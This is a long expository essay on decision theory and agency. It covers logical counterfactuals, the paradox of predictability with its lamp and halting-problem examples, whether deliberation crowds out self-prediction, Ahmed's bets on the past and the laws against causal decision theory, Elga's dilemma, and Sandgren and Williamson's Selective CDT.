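They hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, by assigning something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one such theory, logical induction, which treats each statement of arithmetic like a stock and gives it a new price every day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own action can give each option a probability above zero, so the fraction is well defined. But Demski and Garrabrant note that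 an agent can know its own action without knowing all the consequences of its beliefs, and then the problem returns. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore looks for counterfactuals that remain sensible even when the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may depend on one another. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Whether an agent's behavior meets the definition depends partly on a method for evaluating counterfactuals that everyone has agreed on. The definition presupposes this method, so it doesn't settle what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

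On Lewis's theory, all counterpossibles are trivially true, a view known as vacuism. Huang and Wen (2026) object to this view in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* with two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. To allow for the difference, they add impossible worlds to the possible ones.

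Huang and Wen also separate two kinds of impossibility. Gold has atomic number 79 by its nature, so it cannot have atomic number 50, but we can suppose that it does and still reason with ordinary logic. In worlds that break the laws of logic themselves, any statement may be true or false, whatever the truth of the others. Huang and Wen prove that their rules of inference are sound and complete, meaning that the rules yield all and only the inferences valid in their models.

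In this system, a counterpossible is true if its "then" part is true in every world that a selection function picks out for its "if" part. The system puts only a few general constraints on that function, so it allows "If the agent had taken the ten, it would have got $10" to be true and "If the agent had taken the ten, it would have got nothing" to be false, but it also allows the reverse.

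## Whether an agent can predict its own decision

An agent that follows the chicken rule can't prove what it will do, because if it did, it would do something else. A very simple machine can defeat someone else's prediction in the same way. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, exactly one of which will light at noon. A superintelligent predictor knows every law of physics and exactly how the box works, and has all the computing power it needs. At 11:59 it must announce its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button. A sensor detects which button it pressed, and at noon a circuit lights the bulb of the other color.

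```
def lamp(prediction):
    if prediction == "red":
        return "blue"
    else:
        return "red"
```

Anyone could build this lamp in a deterministic world, and the predictor would be wrong about it every time. Yet Laplace's intelligence was supposed to be able to calculate the whole future of such a world. Philosophers call this conflict the paradox of predictability and have argued about it since Karl Popper and Michael Scriven wrote about it in 1950 and 1965.

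### Inside and outside the system

Suppose a lamp is wired to do the opposite of any prediction about it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce this case to two equations. Let P be the prediction and A what the lamp does. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the wiring makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

More knowledge wouldn't help the predictor. Suppose it presses the red button by default whenever it can't find a solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, can work out beforehand that it will press red and the blue bulb will light. But the predictor can't use this knowledge, because if it pressed blue, the red bulb would light.

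Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only from outside the universe. An external predictor isn't part of the universe, so it can make its prediction match the event. For a predictor inside the universe, the laws and the initial state already fix both the prediction and the event, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. They can still match in some cases. If a lamp lit whichever bulb the predictor named, every prediction would be true. More often, the prediction has almost no effect on the event, as when astronomers calculate the orbit of Jupiter.

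A predictor inside the universe can still predict the lamp correctly. Someone in the same room could write "blue" on a piece of paper, show it to nobody and be correct.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks why we expected determinism to allow a perfect predictor inside the world. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, fixes what happens next, because we could always add another body whose pull would change the result. The list is enough only if nothing else exists, and no observer inside the world can establish that.

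Special relativity leads to a similar conclusion. An event depends only on its past light cone, the region from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it. The lamp's past light cone at noon includes events that were outside it at 11:59. For example, a burst of radiation might arrive at 11:59:30 and destroy the circuit, and nobody in the room could have detected it beforehand. On Ismael's account, deterministic laws connect complete states of the world and don't imply that the events in anyone's past are enough to determine what happens later.

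This rules out a predictor that knows everything, but it doesn't explain why predicting the lamp fails. Usually no radiation arrives, so a predictor that ignored the possibility would still be right about most things in the room. Ismael's explanation for the lamp, which is close to that of Rummens and Cuypers, is that every route from the predictor's data to the lamp's behavior runs through the prediction.

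Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, doubts that there is a paradox. He imagines an empty square on a sheet of paper. You have to indicate whether it will be filled or empty in a few seconds, but you indicate "empty" by filling it in and "filled" by leaving it blank. The task is impossible because of its rules, not because of determinism, and the same is true of the lamp.

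### The halting argument

Victor Gijsbers, in a 2023 paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, traces the paradox to a theorem of Alan Turing's. The theorem is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program `halts` that always gives an answer, and that its answer is always right.
2. Write a second program that asks `halts` about itself and does the opposite:

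```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass        # run forever
    return              # stop
```

3. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` runs forever. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops. The answer is wrong either way.
4. So there is no such program as `halts`.

The program `contrary` calculates the prediction itself, so nobody has to reveal it to the program. According to Takács, Gijsbers infers that putting the predictor outside the universe doesn't help either, because a predictor that follows the same procedure as a program inside will give the same wrong answer.

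Rummens (2022) replies in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that some examples of the paradox are fully decidable. In the lamp example, we can work out both which button the predictor will press and which bulb will light. So undecidability can't be the source of the paradox in every example.

Rummens seems to be right. Turing's theorem rules out a program that correctly predicts whether every program will stop, but it doesn't describe any one program that no predictor can get right. If some faulty version of `halts` answers that `contrary` will stop, anyone who sees the answer can correctly predict that `contrary` will run forever. The lamp and the theorem share only the step of finding out the prediction and doing the opposite.

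Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the real difficulty is self-prediction. Suppose Peter's brain is deterministic and a computer shows him what he will decide. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date, and reading a new one will change his brain again. The argument, adapted from Donald MacKay, shows that Peter can't count on such a prediction. But a change in his brain needn't change his decision. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone hears a prediction that he will help his neighbor fix a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps.

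Predicting one's own complete state is harder. Syrakos imagines a computer that simulates itself at twice the speed of real time. After 5 seconds, it has worked out its complete state at 10 seconds. But that state includes a simulation of its state at 20 seconds, which includes one of its state at 40 seconds, and so on. The computer's finite memory would therefore have to contain its entire future. This problem doesn't stop an agent from predicting a single fact about itself, such as which box it will take.

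### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov calls contradicting a prediction the diagonal step. The chicken rule applies this step to the agent's own proofs. The version in the last section needed a halting oracle, but Nesov points out that an agent only has to remain ignorant of its action until it acts.

Suppose the correct payoffs in Newcomb's problem have proofs no longer than some length L. If the agent also found a spurious payoff with a proof that short, it could combine the two proofs to show that it won't take that action, in a proof only slightly longer than 2L. So the agent can search all proofs up to about that length and act against any conclusion about what it will do. If its formal system is sound, it will find no such conclusions, so no proof of length L or less gives a spurious payoff. One reader objected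 that a longer search means different code, which might make the correct proofs longer too. Nesov agreed that this was possible.

The agent still needs to prove what would follow if it took each action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agent shouldn't be able to prove that it will cooperate, but it helps to be able to prove that if it cooperates, the other agent will too. Nesov suggests that an agent's control over an event may mean that it can predict the event only by assuming something about its own decision.

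An agent with enough computing power can lose this kind of control. In the problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor much weaker than itself. Here is one such agent:

```
def strong_agent():
    if predictor() == "one box":
        one, both = 1000000, 1001000
    else:
        one, both = 0, 1000
    return "both boxes" if both > one else "one box"
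```

The agent runs the predictor, learns the forecast and takes whichever option pays more. The predictor couldn't run this agent in return, but it can read the code and see that `both` is larger whichever forecast it makes. It therefore forecasts two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000, while a program containing only the line `return "one box"` would have got $1,000,000.

A causal decision theorist wouldn't call this a mistake, since the opaque box is already empty when the agent chooses. But Nesov wants an agent that gets the million, so he proposes a two-part repair. The predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent takes both boxes if, early in its search, it proves that the predictor will forecast one-boxing. Such a proof would lead to a contradiction, because the forecast would guarantee that the agent takes one box, but its rule would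 make it take both. A sound agent therefore won't find such a proof early in its search. It may still prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if it takes one box, and act on that.

Wei Dai objected that an agent which searches every proof up to a certain length will eventually find the one that traces the predictor's calculation. Nesov answered that the agent has to decide before it finds that proof. He listed proving that this fix works as an open problem. If it does work, the agent gets the million by not using all its computing power.

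### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers think that people can't predict their own choices while they are still making them. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is deliberating must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probability, not even 50%, to choosing any particular option.

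Wolfgang Spohn had argued for something like the strong thesis in 1977. He held that a person's probabilities show up in the odds at which she will bet. Suppose that you prefer red wine to white, and that the difference is worth $1 to you. Consider three bets that you will drink white:

| Cost of the bet | Payment if you drink white | Net gain | What you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $10 | $4 | Bet and order white |
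| $600 | $604 | $4 | Bet and order white |
| $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.50 | Refuse and order red |

You accept the second bet despite its terrible odds and refuse the third despite its excellent ones, because all that matters is whether the net gain makes up for giving up the red wine. Your bets therefore don't reveal any probability that you will drink white.

Levi's argument uses a bet on the option you prefer. If a bet pays $10 when you order red, it is worth buying at any price below $10, because you can order red and collect. If your betting rate measures your probability, you must be certain that you will order red. Ordering white is then not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is not an option. The same would happen in every decision, so there would never be any options for the rules of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the deliberating agent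 has such probabilities. He accepts that having them could be coherent, but says they would be useless.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is almost certain he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be far less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying. A bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure, and a bet on your own choice does. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), also thinks Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

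Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), objects that you might be prepared to bet that you will order red and also order it, but not to make the bet on its own, if you have any doubt about what you will order. Levi replies that if you control both the bet and the order, there is no room for such doubt, and that if you don't control the order, you aren't deliberating about it.

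But you can control what you order without yet knowing what you will prefer. Hájek makes a related point, that someone may be certain of choosing rationally while still working out which choice is rational. Levi's argument seems to apply only once they have worked that out, when there is little left to deliberate about.

Spohn also argued that the probabilities we assign to our own acts play no part in deciding, since we choose the act we like best however probable it is. Even if that is true, we may have these probabilities and use them for other things. Hájek imagines choosing between jobs at two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. You would naturally think you had become more likely to accept that offer, even though you were still deliberating. And if you are sure your twin will choose as you do, you can't have a probability for his choice without having one for your own.

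These examples count heavily against the strong thesis. The weak thesis is more plausible, because an agent that gives an option zero probability may be unable to evaluate it. Even so, as Hájek says, someone certain she will order red is still able to order white.

The dispute affects more than terminology. Levi argues that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem, because its probabilities imply probabilities for the agent's own choice.

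Ismael thinks a decision is a prediction that makes itself true. She compares it to a machine that is asked "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever the machine displays will be correct, so it can pick the answer with the best effects without risking error. Evidence doesn't restrict what you decide, although it does bear on whether you will carry out the decision. For example, someone who decides to exercise more may have evidence that they won't.

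*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision more sharply. A decision gives you a view of your future based on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. In the paper's example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you can predict, without having decided anything, that you will go.

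### Freedom or ignorance

*The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), defends compatibilism roughly by arguing that you are free if nobody can reliably tell you what you are about to do. Even if determinism is true, you could make it your policy to act against any prediction that someone reveals to you. Ismael's 2019 paper adds that determinism seems threatening because it appears to take this ability away.

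Takács treats unpredictability as necessary for free will, so showing that perfect prediction is impossible removes an obstacle to freedom. Rummens and Cuypers argue that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient. A man who helps with a shed is no less free because somebody foresaw it, and a lamp that can't be predicted still has no free will.

The objection to all such arguments goes back to Baruch Spinoza, whom Syrakos quotes. Spinoza thought that people believe they are free because they are conscious of their actions but ignorant of the causes. Syrakos, who would like libertarian free will to be true, adds that the laws of physics don't depend on what we can calculate. If they determine what an agent will do, the agent's ignorance doesn't change that. The consequence argument also doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict our acts.

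The physicist Seth Lloyd's account explains only why we *feel* free. He argues that because of the halting problem, we can't always tell whether we will reach a decision, and we generally can't find out what it will be by any method simpler than deliberating. Ismael replies that a faster method wouldn't change much, because if you simulated your decision in advance, you could look at the result and do the opposite.

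She also denies that the openness of the future is only ignorance. In relativistic physics, nothing in your causal past fixes your decision until you make it. But the other influences needed to fix it reach you from distant places in the meantime, and you have no more control over those than over the Big Bang. An incompatibilist has no reason to prefer them to causes that were there all along.

Rummens and Cuypers use the paradox to suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear. Someone might go along with a prediction that seems harmless but defy it if he learns that the predictor is using it to manipulate him. He might also reconsider if the prediction reveals that his preferences came from a biological or social mechanism he doesn't endorse. Both responses could occur in a deterministic world.

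This kind of control differs from the lamp's behavior because the person responds to reasons, and the prediction is one more thing for him to consider. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that this control might fit into Fischer's account of guidance control. If so, the unpredictability is a side effect. Someone who never heard a prediction could have just as much control, and `lamp` would have no more of it if every predictor failed.

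## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Someone can be sure that the past and the laws of nature settle what she will do, yet have no idea what that is. She still has to decide, and her belief in determinism usually makes no difference to her choice. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying in the rain whether or not determinism is true. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised two cases in which the belief matters. In both, following causal decision theory (CDT) seems to lead to terrible choices.

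### Betting on the Laws

Let L be the statement that the world follows a particular set of deterministic laws without exception. You have studied the evidence and are 99% sure that L is true. You must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and a bet that pays $1 if L is false. Nothing you do can affect whether L is true, and you care only about the money. You should obviously bet that L is true.

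A follower of CDT compares how likely she would be to win if she bet on L with how likely she would be to win if she bet against it. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, a different choice would have come after the same past, so it would have needed a local miracle. This means that if L is true, it would have been false if you had chosen differently. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, call such a law "modally fragile". There are then three main possibilities:

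| How things actually are | If you bet on L | If you bet against L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and you bet on it | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and you bet against it | $0 | $0 |
| L is false and would be false whatever you did | $0 | $1 |

In the top row, you bet on L and win. If you had bet against it, a miracle would have made L false, so you would have won that bet too. In the middle row, you bet against L and lose, but if you had bet on it, a miracle would have made it false and you would still have lost. Only in the bottom row does your choice affect whether you win, and there you do better by betting against L. (There are also odd worlds in which L fails only just before you choose and would have held if you had chosen differently, but in those the two bets pay the same.)

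Suppose you give the three rows probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. Betting on L is then worth 50 cents and betting against it 51 cents. As McNamara explains, CDT always permits the bet against L, and requires it if you think there is any chance that L would be false whatever you did.

Foreseeing what you will do doesn't help. Dorr (2016) points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that an agent might be disappointed to predict that she will deny the law, because she still believes it and expects to be wrong. But she thinks she would be even less likely to be right if she affirmed it.

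Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines how such an agent would defend herself to a colleague. Scientists are voting on L, and raising a hand means rejecting it. She raises hers, and the colleague asks whether she doubts the evidence. She replies that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she hadn't raised her hand, so she had no way to signal the truth. She adds that the colleague should be grateful, because his own vote would have been wrong if she had kept her hand down. This defence seems unlikely to satisfy him.

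### Betting on the Past

Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, describes an offer Billy makes to Suzie. She must raise or lower her hand, and each movement counts as accepting a bet on P. P is the statement that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
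| Raise her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism and believes she is free to raise or lower her hand. If she lowers it, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and it seems clear that she should lower her hand.

But a follower of CDT would raise it. On Lewis's account, the distant past would have been the same whichever she did. The probability that P is true is therefore a single number, p, which goes into both sums:

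- Raise: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1
- Lower: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10

Raising her hand leaves her $9 better off whatever p is. A bookmaker could keep repeating the offer to someone who reasoned this way and collect a dollar each time.

Ahmed argues that Suzie bets against the laws of nature if she raises her hand. If she in fact raises it, no miracle is needed, and she loses $1. If she in fact lowers it, the nearest world in which she raises it contains a miracle, and in that world she wins $10. So in the worlds that matter to causal decision theory, raising her hand pays $10 if there is a miracle and costs $1 if there isn't. Lowering it pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $10 if there is. Suzie is certain there won't be one. McNamara quotes Boris Kment's remark that the choice seems hopelessly self-undermining, a bit like betting that you won't accept that very bet.

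One could object that the table is misleading, because two of its four results will never happen. If the past determined that Suzie would lower her hand, she won't raise it and collect $10. With those two results crossed out, she chooses between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed replies that a follower of standard CDT can't cross them out. Before Suzie decides, she gives P some probability, and on Lewis's account she has to give the same probability to "If I raised my hand, P would be true", so she can't leave the $10 out of the calculation without changing the theory.

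A better objection concerns the wording of P. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a blog post about the fifth chapter of Ahmed's 2014 book, Schwarz considers a simpler version in which P says that the past is such as to cause you to lower your hand. You can control whether that is true, because if you had raised your hand, the past would not have caused you to lower it. So CDT would agree that you should lower it. Schwarz has a similar complaint about versions that mention "the laws of the actual world" without saying what they are. P is beyond your control only if it is purely about the ancient world, for example that it was in one of the physical states from which a specified set of laws leads to your lowering your hand.

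How Billy settles the bet also matters. If he infers whether P is true by looking at Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the past, so CDT again recommends that she lower it. Some of the feeling that she should obviously lower her hand may come from these easier versions.

### The parity with Newcomb's problem

Betting on the Past has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The ancient state of the world takes the place of the forecast, and lowering her hand corresponds to taking only the opaque box. In each problem, one option is better whatever the settled fact is, but people who choose it end up with less money.

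The dominance reasoning that leads causal decision theorists to take both boxes also leads Suzie to raise her hand. If that reasoning is bad in her case, they need some other reason to take both boxes. Ahmed would be glad to see them give up two-boxing, since his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* defends evidential decision theory (EDT), as Weirich (2015) notes in a review. Under EDT, Suzie compares the $1 she can expect to win if she lowers her hand with the $1 she can expect to lose if she raises it.

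Ahmed gives two reasons why Suzie's bet adds to the old dispute, despite its similarity to Newcomb's problem. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were certain to be right, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand. This included the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory must somehow agree. Second, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is far-fetched. Ahmed says that only a "space cadet", Richard Jeffrey's phrase, would believe that a supernatural being had forecast his next act, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

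Ahmed's poll can also support the opposite conclusion. If people who would take both boxes would also lower their hands, they may be responding to a real difference between the two problems. With an ordinary predictor, who is right 99% of the time, a few people take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, whereas nobody ever wins Suzie's $10. But the difference shrinks as the predictor improves. If the same past state determined both a perfect forecast and the choice, nobody would leave with $1,001,000 either.

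### Keeping the laws and changing the past

The arguments against CDT in both cases used Lewis's local miracles. Dorr prefers the rival account, which keeps the laws and lets the past differ. On this account, if you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, the microscopic state of the world would have been slightly different at every earlier time, but history would have been approximately the same until shortly before the blink.

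Lewis doubted that two deterministic worlds could stay nearly alike for long, because small differences grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, two histories stay as close as we like for any finite time if their initial states are similar enough.

His main argument is about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a falsehood. This sounds absurd. It would also mean that whenever Frank regretted doing something foolish, he could console himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he hadn't done it.

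Dorr's account also has an odd consequence. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the early state of the universe, together with L, entails that there is no glass of water on her lectern today. On Dorr's view, if there had been a glass of water there, her career would have been a mistake. He finds this much easier to accept, because anyone who stakes a career on such a claim has made its success depend on whether someone puts out a glass. The laws are probably simple enough for someone to study, but a fact about the early universe that settles where a glass stands today would be far too complicated for anyone to write down.

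If CDT uses Dorr's counterfactuals, you should bet on L, because L would have been true whichever bet you took. Suzie should lower her hand, because if she raised it, the ancient past would have been slightly different and P would have been false. You should still take both boxes in the usual Newcomb problem, because microscopic differences in the past would not have changed the prediction.

These are the answers most people want, but the theory no longer relies only on causation. Dorr accepts that an event can depend counterfactually on your choice without your choice causing it. According to Schwarz, Ahmed objects that a theory based on this kind of dependence doesn't deserve to be called causal. Dorr replies that two-boxers naturally defend themselves by saying how much they *would* get from each option, so a theory that uses counterfactuals is still well motivated. Schwarz prefers Dorr's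 theory to EDT but isn't happy with it. If Suzie lowers her hand, that isn't why P is true, and nothing good results from it, so it is hard to see what was good about lowering it.

Schwarz also describes a mirror image of Betting on the Laws. Suppose you have very strong evidence for P, perhaps because God told you, and you assert P by lowering your arm and deny it by raising it. If L is true and the past varies with your choice, you would be right either way, since P would be true if you lowered your arm and false if you raised it. So your evidence for P gives you no reason to assert it. Schwarz argues that the theory even favors denying P, because there are worlds with other laws in which P is false whatever you do. That step is doubtful, because there are presumably also worlds with other laws in which P is true whatever you do.

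The difficulty is worse if you have strong evidence for both L and P and must accept or reject them together. You accept them by lowering your arm, and together they entail that you will lower it. If you suppose that you raise your arm, and so reject them, then L and P can't both be true and your rejection must be correct. This holds however we interpret the supposition, so even a follower of EDT seems to have a reason to reject what all the evidence supports.

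Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that causal decision theory has a problem whether a different choice would have required the laws of nature to be broken or the universe to have started differently.

### Elga's dilemma

One might hope that somebody will eventually find an account of counterfactuals that avoids all this. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no such account can give a causal decision theorist everything she wants. Let D be the statement that certain deterministic laws hold, which you think more likely than not. Elga compares two cases in which you have the same options and the same probabilities, but want different things:

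- In "Betting on the laws", you raise your hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D. You care only about being right.
- In "Newcomb on the past", H is the statement that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You very much want H to be true, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down.

In "Betting on the laws", you should surely raise your hand. In "Newcomb on the past", a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down, because she can't affect the world of 1900 and is better off that way whether or not H is true. If H is worth $1,000,000 to her and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

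Elga's proof covers every theory that evaluates an act by supposing that you perform it and then taking the expected value of what might follow. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all do this, and they differ only in how they make the supposition. Let R(X) be the probability of X supposing that you raise your hand, and K(X) its probability supposing that you keep it down.

1. R(D) ≤ R(H). If you raise your hand and D is true, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to your raising it, so H is true.
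2. R(H) ≤ K(H). If supposing that you raise your hand made H more likely, a large enough prize for H would make it worth raising your hand in "Newcomb on the past".
3. K(H) ≤ K(not D). If H is true and you keep your hand down anyway, D must be false.
4. So R(D) ≤ K(not D).

Line 4 means that you are at least as likely to be right if you deny D as if you affirm it. The theory therefore doesn't require you to raise your hand in "Betting on the laws". No theory of this kind can give both the causal answer about 1900 and the right answer about the laws, whatever account of counterfactuals it uses. With Lewis's miracles, CDT gives only the first. Dorr avoids the wrong answer about the laws by rejecting line 2.

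A causal decision theorist therefore has to reject one of the two answers or give up theories of this kind. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, finds all three claims very appealing and leaves open which one to reject. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) challenges Elga's assumption that a follower of CDT must start from the same prior probabilities when making suppositions in both cases.

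### Accepting the verdict

Some causal decision theorists keep the theory unchanged and accept that Suzie should raise her hand. Schwarz leans this way about Betting on the Past. He regards P as in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand. The prediction would be good news, but she can't control whether it was made, so she may as well take the better bet.

On this view, Suzie can defend her choice after losing her dollar by pointing out that P was false, so she would have lost $10 if she had lowered her hand. She did as well as anyone could have with that past. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty can make the same defense, since it would have been empty even if they had taken it alone.

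But Suzie's defense is weaker than the two-boxer's. If the two-boxer had taken only the opaque box, it would have been empty on both Lewis's account of counterfactuals and Dorr's. If Suzie had chosen differently, she would have lost $10 on Lewis's account, in a world with a miracle, but won $1 on Dorr's. Some causal decision theorists recommend preparing for Newcomb's problem by becoming a different sort of chooser beforehand. Suzie can't do this for her problem, because the relevant state of the world is millions of years older than she is.

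*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Simone is convinced of determinism and is 99% sure of H, a statement about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Under CDT the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, and declining is worth nothing. Yet if she bets, the only possible outcome is that she loses $10.

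As Simone becomes more confident that she will bet, she should become less confident of H. But the bet looks worthwhile until the probability of H falls to about 0.1%, and by then she is almost certain to bet and lose. Sandgren and Williamson call people who accept this "die-hard causalists", and ask them why it isn't wishful thinking to do something that can turn out well only if the laws are different. They add that if the die-hards are right, CDT is at least compatible with determinism.

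The verdict is much harder to accept in Betting on the Laws. Suzie can at least complain that her past was unfavorable. Someone who bets against L has no similar complaint, because a bet on L was available and she believes that L is true and that she can't affect it. Schwarz doesn't mind the verdict about the past, but he thinks the right choice here is surely to affirm L. He reports that James Joyce ends up defending the opposite answer.

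### Denying that there is a choice

Another way to keep CDT unchanged is to say that it doesn't apply to these bets. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, takes this view furthest. On his account, a person deciding between two options tries to estimate how an observer who knew everything causally upstream of the choice would value each one. If determinism is true, that observer would already know which option she will take, so the value of the other is undefined. Pruss concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate.

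Pruss's argument proves too much. A determinist can decide whether to carry an umbrella, and we can criticize her if she decides badly. If he were right, she could ignore the clouds as reasonably as the student in the idle argument ignored his books.

McNamara cites Joyce and Toby Solomon for the claim that nobody who faces one of Ahmed's bets can see herself as free. He adds that Joyce regards this as a special feature of certain problems, not as a consequence of believing in determinism alone. As Elga explains the argument, CDT needs a list of ways the world might be that don't depend on what you do, each of which must determine what every act would lead to. In an ordinary bet on a coin, the list can be "heads" and "tails". In Betting on the Past, one item would be that P and the relevant laws are both true. But that entails that Suzie lowers her hand, so it can't determine what would happen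 if she raised it.

This restricted claim doesn't apply to the umbrella case, but it has a strange result. Before Billy arrives, Suzie can choose whether to raise her hand. Once he attaches certain payments to the two movements, she can't, although her brain, her muscles and the laws of nature haven't changed. Being offered a bet doesn't seem like something that could take away someone's freedom.

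Joyce could answer that Suzie is as free as ever, and that only the dominance argument fails. Elga notes that Joyce's claim is about which cases are genuine Newcomb problems. This answer is more plausible, and it would block the argument for raising her hand. But she will still either raise her hand or lower it, and the answer doesn't settle which she should do. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what she should do in either of Ahmed's cases. That is hard to believe, because someone who is nearly sure of L and wants to be right should obviously bet on it.

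Ahmed objects that, on this reply, any evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people like us. He thinks a decision theory should cover the decisions we face, whether or not they are free in the incompatibilist sense. EDT covers Suzie's decision without difficulty.

He also argues that the problem doesn't need determinism. Suppose that the laws involve chance, and that an ancient event Q is 20% likely to have happened if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Billy offers her these bets:

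| | Q happened | Q didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | wins $3 | loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | wins $1 | loses $3 |

Raising her hand is $2 better for Suzie in both columns, so she raises it if she follows CDT. People who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents on average. Nothing determines what Suzie will do, so nobody can say that determinism has taken away her choice. But this version is also a weaker objection to CDT, because some people who raise their hands do win the $3, and Q is now much like the forecast of a predictor who is right 80% of the time. Anyone who takes both boxes against such a predictor will probably be content to raise a hand here.

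## Proposed repairs to causal decision theory

Under ordinary CDT, raising her hand looks better to Suzie only because the theory gives weight to two results she knows she can't get, winning $10 and losing $10. The most direct repair is to exclude those results from the calculation.

### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson propose a rule called Selective CDT. It starts from a list of states, each of which fixes what every act would lead to. In Suzie's case one state is P, that the ancient past and the laws determine that she lowers her hand, and the other is not-P. The rule has three steps:

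1. For each act, set aside any state in which performing that act would break the laws of nature.
2. Still for that act, rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Use the rescaled probabilities to calculate the act's expected value, and choose the act with the highest. Never choose an act that has no states left.

If P is true, Suzie can't lawfully raise her hand, so only not-P remains for that act. If P is false, she can't lawfully lower it, so only P remains for that one:

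- Raise: 1 × (−$1) = −$1
- Lower: 1 × $1 = $1

Suzie therefore lowers her hand. Simone's bet could win her a car only if the laws of nature were different, so she now values it at −$10 instead of $9,899.90 and turns it down. In the usual Newcomb problem, a predictor can make a mistake without breaking a law of nature, so the first step excludes nothing and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

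In ordinary CDT an agent can ignore a state only by giving it a probability of zero, which removes it for every act. Selective CDT lets her ignore it for one act and count it for another. Sandgren and Williamson show why this matters with a case in which each state rules out a different act:

| | State P (rules out A) | State Q (rules out B) | State R (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
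| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Someone nearly certain of P would choose A under ordinary CDT, hoping for the 100 that she can't get without violating the laws of nature. Under Selective CDT, A is worth nothing, while B and C are worth 10 each. The case is also awkward for the view that bets like Suzie's aren't real decisions, because two acts remain open whichever state is actual.

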